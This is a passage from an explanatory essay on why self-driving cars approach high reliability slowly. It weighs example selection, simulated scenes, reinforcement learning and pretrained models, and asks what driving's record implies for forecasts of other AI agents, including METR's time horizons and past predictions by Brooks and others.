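3. Keep the closest ones, which are the hardest to classify.
4. Train a new model on those alone.

With randomly chosen examples, the perceptron's errors follow a power law with an exponent of 1. If engineers keep the same share of the data as the collection grows, say the hardest fifth, errors fall quickly at first and then return to that power law. But if they keep a smaller share as it grows, errors fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, because the model still learns something new from each added example.

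Selecting examples beats the power law only when measured per example kept. The whole collection must keep growing, because the fleet has to record a rare scene before anyone can select it. Selection therefore reduces labelling and computing, but not driving by much.

It also needs a very good ranking. If the rough model's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large collection doesn't help further, and errors follow a power law again. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. Every ranking method they tried also worsened the imbalance between common and rare categories, which is a serious drawback for a company looking for rare scenes. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score generally fails when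 engineers keep 30% of the data or less, and so can't beat the power law.

Driving experiments show a smaller but useful gain. Zheng and colleagues cut path error by 23% on one rare scenario with 1,926 added examples, and by 33% on another with 16,864, while keeping the total amount of training data constant. Based on the exponent they measured for driving as a whole, collecting more data of every kind would have required about 6 million and 15 million extra examples for the same cuts. Choosing the right examples therefore took hundreds or thousands of times fewer of them. The team could choose them only because its cars had already recorded those scenes.

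A more systematic method decides how much of each kind of data to add. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided recordings into groups, in their main tests by city. Short trial runs told them how quickly each group improved a driving score that combines nine measures, such as avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane. They described the gain from n clips of group i by

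gain = a_i · (1 − e^(−n/τ_i))

where a_i is the most that the group can add to the score and τ_i determines how soon its clips stop helping. A program then adds one clip at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain. Suppose clips from one city can add up to 4 points, with τ = 500, and clips from another up to 2 points, with τ = 2,000. A first clip from each adds 0.008 and 0.001 points. The program takes about 1,040 clips from the first city before another would add as little as a clip from the second.

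This method matched the score from the full data set with 42% less data, which is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much data. At β = 0.5, that would raise the distance between failures by about 30%. This gain is worthwhile, but a company gets it only once, while each further nine at that exponent needs a hundred times as much data. The formula also assumes a ceiling for every group, which implies that lasting progress requires new kinds of data. The researchers chose the formula because it was convenient for selecting clips, and they did not set out to prove that such ceilings exist. Their larger collection held only about 90 hours of driving.

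### Simulated and generated scenes

A simulator can produce situations that the fleet has never recorded. Engineers can build a virtual town by hand, reconstruct a real scene from recordings and change it, or use a world model, a model trained on video to generate what the car's sensors would show as the car moves.

Waymo (2026) announced a world model based on Genie 3, which Waymo trained further to produce laser distance readings (lidar) as well as camera images. Because Google DeepMind had trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos, the model can simulate things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Its published examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture.

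Waymo's engineers can vary a scene by changing what the car does, for instance to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can move other road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights. They can also change the weather or create an entirely new scene by describing it in words, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into the readings Waymo's own sensors would have produced.

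Reconstructions of recorded scenes, like those Zheng and colleagues used in their closed-loop test, look wrong when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route, because no camera recorded the scene from there. A world model fills in the missing view, but it may do so wrongly, and the error may be hard to notice in a scene that nobody has recorded.

Generating full sensor data also takes a lot of computation. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that running every simulation from camera images to a planned path would be very inefficient. Waymo's software also uses a simpler description of the scene, with objects, roads, signs and speed limits, so the company can simulate these directly when the images don't matter.

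Developers can check a simulation's realism by rebuilding a recorded scene and testing whether the same software detects the same objects and drives the same way in the recording and the simulation. They can also compare how often simulated and real drivers brake hard or leave small gaps. The strictest check is whether software that fails more often in simulation also fails more often on the road. All these checks need real recordings, which are scarcest for the rare scenes that developers most want to simulate. For example, developers can check that a generated elephant looks right, but they have little evidence about how elephants behave in traffic.

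A small error in a simulation's realism can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose a truck facing the wrong way blocks the road once in 10 million miles, and the car fails in one of 20 simulated versions. The estimate is then one failure in 200 million miles. If the simulated drivers around the truck are too cautious, and the car would really fail one time in four, the true rate is one in 40 million. A company must also learn from real roads how often the scene occurs, so it can't estimate its overall failure rate from simulation alone.

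Waymo says its software has driven billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads at the time of the announcement. It published videos of the generated scenes but no measurements of how realistic the scenes were or how much they improved its driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) still describes recordings from the road as the foundation of training, and says developers must calibrate virtual scenes carefully to keep behaviour in them realistic.

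Koopman objects that engineers simulate only what they have thought of, and world models only partly solve this problem. A program can generate thousands of random variations, some of which will surprise the engineers. But simulating one car at a time, however realistically, would not have revealed the failure in San Francisco's power cut, when many cars sent requests for remote help at once. Someone would have had to think of simulating the whole fleet and its support staff.

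### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning does not need a human example of every situation. The model drives in a simulator, a scoring program rewards progress and penalizes collisions, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. The developer can start each run a few seconds before the danger, so the model can train on a once-in-a-million-miles situation thousands of times. The model's own small steering errors also play out in the simulator, so it can learn to correct them.

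The result depends on the rewards. Suppose passing a stopped van earns five points more than waiting, but causes a collision in one of 50 simulated runs. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, collisions lower the average score for passing by only two points, so the model learns to pass. If the penalty is 1,000 points, they lower it by 20, and the model learns to wait. Poorly chosen penalties can therefore produce a reckless car or one that blocks traffic. Waymo uses a separate model, which it calls the critic, to find interesting events and judge the driving in them.

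*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) directly compares copying human drivers with combining imitation and reinforcement learning. It describes a model trained on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and tested on scenes sorted by likelihood of collision. Imitation could do well on the easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures in the hardest scenes by more than 38%.

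Newer methods report further gains, but they don't measure them against imitation alone. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) describes a planner that learns to correct its own proposed actions, and compares it with several other planners in simulation. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares its method with a standard form of reinforcement learning on scenes from Waymo's data that were altered to be dangerous.

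| Study | Compared with | Reduction in failures or collisions | Scenes per failure multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitation Is Not Enough* | Imitation alone | More than 38% | 1.6 |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | Best competing planner | More than 20% | 1.25 |
| *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* | Another reinforcement learning method | 70% | 3.3 |

None of these gains is a full nine, which would multiply the last column by ten. At β = 0.5, imitation alone would need about 2.6 times as much training data to match the improvement. The comparisons use fixed amounts of data, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning changes the exponent or gives a one-time improvement.

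Practice alone may not be enough either. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* also includes a simulated hazard that the car can't see until late. Failures continued after extended training, and the researchers concluded that repeated exposure to the hazard did not reliably produce safe driving. They got better results when an expert guided the model's exploration, which brings back some of the human help that reinforcement learning was supposed to avoid.

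*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning needs millions of simulated interactions, and that what a model learns in them may not carry over to real roads. It also says that current methods focus more on the automated car than on varying the behaviour of the traffic around it. If simulated drivers always brake when the car cuts in, for example, the model may learn to cut in too often.

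### Models that have learned from the internet

A fleet may never record an elephant on the road, but pictures of elephants are common online. A vision-language model learns from large collections of images and text to connect pictures with words. Engineers can train such a model further to produce a driving path instead of a sentence. It might then recognize an animal missing from the driving data, or use general knowledge about roadworks to tell Koopman's construction worker from the pedestrian resting a hand on a stop sign.

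Waymo tried this in a research model called EMMA. Dolgov said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that a model of this kind drives remarkably well in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude away" from what a driverless car needs. He thought it might be enough for driver assistance, which requires much less reliability. He gave no failure rates, but his assessment is somewhat more credible because his own company built the model.

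In its cars, Waymo uses general knowledge less directly. It starts with a large foundation model of how the physical world and traffic work, and specializes it into a driver, a simulator and the critic. Each of these models is too large or slow for its final job, so Waymo uses it to train a smaller, faster one. The small driver runs in the car. Dolgov says that connecting these models to vision-language models has given strong results in new situations with few or no examples.

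Sorscher and colleagues measured a benefit of such pretraining in an experiment unrelated to driving. They took a model that had already learned from a large collection of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The model did at least as well with a well-chosen tenth of the pictures as with all of them. A driving model with similar general knowledge might also need fewer examples of each rare object. But cats and trucks are common in photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the benefit extends to things that are rare everywhere.

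Driving also takes more than recognizing objects. A caption that identifies an elephant doesn't tell the car how much room to leave. Dolgov gives winter weather as another limit, because a vision-language model doesn't provide the heated sensors or the control on slippery roads that a car needs.

The small model in the car may also miss some of what the large model has learned. It learns from what the large model does in the scenes the developer runs. If those scenes include no animals, the small model may not learn to react to them, even though the large one can. Generated scenes could fill this gap, but a small model may still lack the capacity to retain what it learns about every rare case.

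### New curves or one long curve

Even if these methods succeed, Seltz-Axmacher could have been right about supervised learning, if its progress flattened and other methods then started new curves, as successive manufacturing techniques did for chips. Dolgov's history of the field fits this account. He lists a breakthrough in image recognition around 2013, then the transformer (the design behind today's language models), then vision-language models. He calls Waymo's change from many small learned components to a system built around AI a "big discontinuous jump".

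Jeon and colleagues' comparison of imitation with trial and error also fits it, as does the jump in Tesla's record at version 14. But the experiment was small, and Tesla has not published what caused the jump.

The other account is that supervised learning never stopped improving, and developers simply used more of it. Waymo's scaling experiment supports this, apart from its signs of a floor. In the summary of a talk, *AI for Autonomous Driving at Scale* (Vanhoucke and Shehab), Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke also presents scaling laws as a guide to better driving. Waymo uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a model that has already learned from data. Training a smaller model on a large model's outputs is still supervised learning, because those outputs replace an annotator's labels as the right answers. A model that learns from video by predicting the next moment also has right answers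 to learn from, because the recording shows what happened next.

Models trained at this scale can also acquire abilities that nobody planned. Dolgov describes a Waymo car that slowed for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Laser pulses had passed under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of the person's moving feet, and the software had inferred a pedestrian from it. This supports the hope that what a model learns in one situation can help it in many unexpected ones, but it is a single example chosen by a company executive.

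Which account is right depends partly on what "supervised learning" means. Modern systems have largely moved beyond it if it requires a person to label each example, but they still depend on it heavily if it means learning from examples paired with right answers. Seltz-Axmacher's practical claim was about cost, which doesn't depend on the definition. His claim is wrong if new methods make the late nines of reliability affordable, but not if they only make the early ones cheaper.

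Dolgov is surprisingly close to Seltz-Axmacher on this point. He says successive breakthroughs "drastically reshape that early part of the curve", but that going the full distance remains very hard. He cites an engineering rule of thumb that each further nine takes ten times as much work, while Karpathy thinks each takes the same amount. Under Dolgov's rule, if the first nine takes one unit of work, six nines take 111,111 units. A new method that eliminated the work for the first three would produce an impressive demonstration but save only 111 units, or about 0.1% of the total.

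His rule does not imply a ceiling, though, as long as effort keeps growing. A method that made all the work ten times more productive would add about one nine.

Waymo's engineers have become more confident about the long tail, but they don't claim to have solved it. Drago Anguelov, who led its research, said in a 2021 talk that handling cases with almost no examples was "still an open research problem". In February 2025 Vanhoucke said that the long tail dominated the company's work, and that he hoped large models would speed it up. He said Waymo's fleet regularly meets events that a human driver might meet once in a lifetime. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, so they would meet such an event five or six times a week.

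By 2026, Dolgov saw no gaps in the core technology. He said Waymo had taken about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to carrying the public in four cities, and had then opened four more in a single day. But he also said the company could not move its San Francisco driver to London without first collecting local data, adapting the software and validating it. Faster expansion shows that Waymo can reuse more of its work, but doesn't measure how quickly rare failures are disappearing.

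If the newer methods start a new curve, the failure rate on real roads should eventually fall faster than before. Waymo's injury-crash rate shows no clear sign of this yet. That is weak evidence against the methods, because Waymo announced its world model only in February 2026 and other drivers probably cause many of the remaining crashes.

To separate the two accounts more clearly, a developer could train one series of models by imitation alone and another with generated scenes and reinforcement learning, using the same increasing amounts of road data, and then count each model's failures in rare real scenes held out of training. If the imitation models levelled off while the others kept improving, the newer methods would have started a new curve. If both series improved at the same rate, with one ahead by a constant factor, the newer methods would have reduced the data needed without changing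 how fast that amount grows with each further nine of reliability.

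## What driving tells forecasters about other AI systems

Driving was one of the first practical jobs that companies tried to automate with machine learning, so forecasters often use it to judge how soon other AI systems will work without supervision. Some conclude from the delays in self-driving cars that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, is still far away. How strong that conclusion is depends on how closely other work resembles driving.

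### The argument for caution

Bouchard, who thinks Tesla has shown that more data won't solve self-driving, sees "no plausible reason" why the problem would still be unsolved if AGI were close. This argument is valid if AGI has to include driving, since a system can't do everything people do until it can drive. But it doesn't establish the order in which AI will master different jobs, and driving could be among the last. METR expects the date at which AI automates its own research, or the whole economy, to depend on the skills AI is slowest to master. The delay in self-driving is therefore better evidence against early forecasts of full automation than against early forecasts of automated programming.

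Karpathy told Patel that a demonstration is easy but a product is hard wherever failure does serious harm. He includes production software, because one mistake can open a security hole or leak millions of personal records, but not "vibe coding", casual programming in which people accept the AI's code with little checking. He therefore expects AI agents to need many nines of reliability, as cars do. He called general software engineering "a much harder problem" in some ways, because driving is only one of thousands of things people do.

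AI agents also produce far more work than a person, so errors that are rare per hour of work happen more often overall. Suppose a programmer breaks an important system once in seven years of full-time work, or about 14,000 hours. A thousand copies of an agent with the same error rate, working nonstop at human speed, would together break one about every 14 hours. Koopman expects the same effect as robotaxi fleets grow.

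### How fast other abilities have grown

METR's comparison from July 2025 is the main evidence against treating driving as typical. It covered Tesla's driver assistance and nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. For software, mathematics and science questions, the best models' time horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every four months multiplies a horizon by about 33,000, while doubling every 20 months multiplies it by eight.

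METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but driving was the only domain with data from real use. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train models on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. METR doesn't know whether AI is worse at real work than at benchmarks by a constant factor or also improves more slowly. If it improves more slowly, driving may be a better guide to other AI systems' progress at real work than its position in the comparison suggests.

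Time horizons also don't suit every task. The length of a video had little effect on how well models answered questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether a model could do it. METR recommends reporting a success rate instead in such cases.

In January 2026, METR published new estimates for software and research tasks, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

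By May 2026 even the new tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The series therefore can't show whether growth has since continued or slowed. METR still prefers an exponential to an S-curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in the early data would give the S-curve a very different ceiling.

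*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast written after the January update, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can increase that share quickly while it is small, but not indefinitely. Progress in driving slows in the same way when a company's fleet of cars stops growing.

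### Bouchard's claims a year later

Later figures make it possible to check two factual claims in Bouchard's December 2025 post. Early that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would write 90% of software code by the end of the year. Bouchard's first claim was that nothing close to this had happened, even at Anthropic.

Amodei missed his date, but his own company soon came closer to his prediction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's own count doesn't measure how much checking and correction the code needed, and Tesla's mileage with a supervising driver has a similar limitation. Bouchard also predicted that AI would not write 90% of commercial production code within another year. A figure from one AI developer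 can't settle that, because most software companies work differently.

She also claimed that Waymo's small fleet, about 2,000 cars in August 2025, showed that the company had not solved self-driving. That number was already out of date when she used it. Oh (2026), in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, reports more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, and Sacra reports about 4,000 in 14 cities in November 2026. Paid rides had grown faster, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months.

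The published number of rides then stopped rising. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) had forecast a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but according to FutureSearch, a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. Rides may still have grown somewhat, since Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million. However, Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles had no passenger, even though September was its busiest month yet in California.

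Bouchard was right that robotaxis were still far from replacing ordinary cars. But fleet size is a poor test of whether the software works, because it also depends on permits, demand, profit and how many cars a company can build.

### From an even chance to 99%

METR's main figure, the 50% time horizon, describes a level of reliability far too low for most unsupervised work. If an agent fails at a constant rate throughout a task, its chance of completing a task of length t is

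P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. P is 99% when t = h · log2(1/0.99), or about h/69. METR credits Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, with pointing out that a task made of many steps that must all succeed implies an exponential rule like this one.

By the same arithmetic, a Tesla that averages 1,950 miles between critical disengagements has a 50% chance of driving about 1,350 miles without one. The chance rises to 99% only for trips of about 20 miles or less.

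METR's measurements at 80% success suggest that real agents do worse than the constant-rate rule predicts. Under that rule, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For the original GPT-4, it was about a sixth (37 seconds versus 3.5 minutes). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it was about a fourteenth (63 minutes versus 14.5 hours) in METR's first estimates, from February 2026. METR corrected an error in its calculations the next month, so these ratios are approximate.

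METR itself fits a logistic curve, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A value of about 0.53 fits both of the February estimates for Opus 4.6. The table compares the longest tasks it could complete under each rule.

| Chance of success | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 14.5 hours |
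| 80% | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 2.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| 99% | 13 minutes | 9 seconds |

The nine-second figure is extrapolated far beyond the two points that determine the curve. The difference between 13 minutes and nine seconds shows how little we can infer about high reliability from a 50% horizon. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

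Even the 80% horizon can depend on a handful of short tasks. A commenter discussing *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* suggested that Opus 4.5 would have had a far longer 80% horizon if it had succeeded at every task shorter than a minute. The model completed only a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours, so length was clearly not all that made a task hard.

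Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell these tasks apart in advance could give the agent only those it handles well, much as Waymo chooses where its cars drive. But METR runs each task only six times, and an agent with 90% reliability has a 53% chance of succeeding all six times. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of 99% reliability.

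METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as those at 50% and 80%. If they do, then under the constant-rate rule the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doublings after the 50% horizon. That delay is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every 131 days, as it has for software since 2023, and about ten years at Tesla's rate. With the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, the delay for software would be about four and a half years. Karpathy's warning about the gap between a demonstration and a product can therefore be right even if software agents close that gap much faster than cars do.

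### What sets driving apart

Several features of driving make it slow to automate, and other kinds of work share some of them.

| What slows driving | Work that shares it | Work that mostly avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that nobody can undo | Surgery, bank transfers, changes to a live database | Drafts, code in a test environment |
| A fraction of a second to react | Drones, household robots | Research, programming |
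| A small computer on board | Drones, robots, phone apps that work offline | Anything that can run in a data centre |
| Data from the physical world | Robotics, laboratory experiments | Mathematics and code that a computer can check |
| Permits and liability | Medicine, aviation | Most office software |
| A very low acceptable failure rate | Running a power grid, production code without review | Work in which someone can reject bad answers |

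A programmer can test code written by an AI agent and restore the old version if something breaks. But if the agent sends money or leaks private records, nobody can undo it. The same agent may therefore be ready to write code long before it is ready to operate a live system by itself.

A car also has to act too quickly to try ten answers and compare them. Patel argued that office work has no such time limit, so AI can use much larger models for it. Karpathy mostly agreed, though he expects some pressure for speed there too, because serving very many users takes so much computing power.

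Driving models are small. The largest in Waymo's scaling experiment had 118 million parameters. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that language models have hundreds of billions, too many for a phone or the cheaper chips inside a robot. A future model could therefore drive well when run in a data centre but be too large to run on a car's computer.

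Driving probably differs from programming most in its need for physical data. A coding agent can practise on thousands of problems at once while a program scores the results, but even a large fleet of cars may need years to collect enough examples of a rare road hazard. Karpathy called purely digital work "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He also accepted Patel's point that another copy of a software agent costs far less than another car.

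Robots that care for people are even harder to develop, because customers don't already have a fleet of them collecting data. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks writes that nobody has yet solidly demonstrated a robot that can do even one such job, like helping an elderly person out of bed. The driving record is a better guide to progress in care robots than to progress in programming.

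Permits and liability can slow a product that already works. Karpathy expects other AI systems to raise their own legal and insurance questions, and to face some equivalent of people placing traffic cones on robotaxis to disable them. Software companies can often release a product first and deal with such questions later, but driverless car companies generally can't.

Driving is especially demanding because it requires such a low failure rate. At Waymo's current rate, a five-mile ride has about one chance in 300,000 of ending in an injury crash. Under the constant-rate rule, an agent with a 14.5-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks lasting a quarter of a second. The comparison is harsh, since an injury is much worse than most failed programming tasks. But software that controls a power grid without supervision might have to meet a similar standard, while a tool that suggests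 mathematical proofs can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong.

Patel offered another reason to expect faster progress outside driving. Much of the work on driving went into perception and basic common sense, which newer models acquire from general training. Moving AI into a new profession might then be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city than building one from scratch. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and have gaps in what they can do. He conceded that driving may have been harder in one respect, since engineers had to build a special-purpose system instead of drawing on a more general one.

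### How the forecasters did

Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of forecasts about self-driving. He published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He also tracks 20 predictions that company executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he finds that none has come true, even late.

His own predictions were much more cautious. Most give a year before which he thought something would not happen.

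| Brooks's prediction | Not before | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in one major US city | 2032 | About eight years too late, if remote assistance is allowed |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

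This way of scoring favours pessimists. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 counts as correct even if it never happens, so it can fail only by being too pessimistic. The second prediction in the table nearly failed this way. Brooks wrote at the start of 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had described, "8 years earlier than I predicted", but he didn't count it as a miss because people still helped the cars remotely.

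Remote help is a real difference, but Brooks has not treated it consistently. In 2026, when he judged his prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services like Waymo's despite their remote help. This was generous to his critics because it made the prediction easier to prove wrong. Under the same rule, his 2032 date was wrong.

Some of his later judgements were also too pessimistic. In January 2025 he wrote that real data were not bearing out the promise of safer driving, but Waymo's record now shows far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service that September, although few are in service so far.

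Other sceptics also claimed too soon that they had been proved right. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) called them "ultimately validated" after authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That had happened to Cruise, but Waymo went on to provide more than 14 million trips in 2025, over three times as many as the year before.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks (2025) tells readers to remember the failed driving forecasts when they hear that language models will cause mass job losses within a couple of years. He argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same.

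Brooks's warning applies better to jobs than to abilities. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that AI would be better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Brooks replies that the world needs more of them than ever. A reader told Bouchard that AI had become much better at interpreting scans but that radiologists do more than that. In January 2026, Brooks acknowledged that coding assistants had made real and rapid progress over the previous year.

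### Demonstration, service and wide use

Forecasters often confuse three dates in driving: when a car first drives itself in a demonstration, when a company first offers driverless rides, and when most people use such cars. Karpathy traces the first demonstrations to a self-driving truck at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. The public could not ride in driverless taxis until more than 30 years later, and wide use is still distant.

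Americans drive almost 9 billion miles a day, according to a figure Brooks quotes. Waymo drives 6 million miles a week, or about one mile for every 10,000 that Americans drive. To reach half of the total, Waymo would have to double its mileage more than 12 times. That would take about seven years if its mileage grew as fast as its rides did through March 2026, or 12 years if it doubled once a year. When an interviewer asked Vanhoucke, the Waymo engineer, when robotaxis would do more driving than people in the US, he said he wasn't sure it would happen in his lifetime.

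Optimists took early demonstrations as a sign that a driverless service was close, as Karpathy did after his perfect ride in about 2014. Bouchard made a different mistake by treating the lack of wide use as evidence that the technology for a service didn't work.

METR's horizons mostly help date the first stage for other kinds of AI, because they measure success on self-contained test tasks that a program can score. An AI agent reaches the second stage in a given job when a company lets it act without anyone checking each result and accepts the consequences of its errors. Anthropic's share of AI-written code falls between the two stages, since the code is in real use but the company hasn't reported how much human checking it needs.

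The gap between the second and third stages could be much shorter for software than for cars. A company with a reliable coding agent can run more copies wherever it has computing power, without building vehicles or mapping cities. Driving is more informative about the gap between the first two stages, because an agent that works half the time may still be many doublings away from one that a company can run unsupervised.
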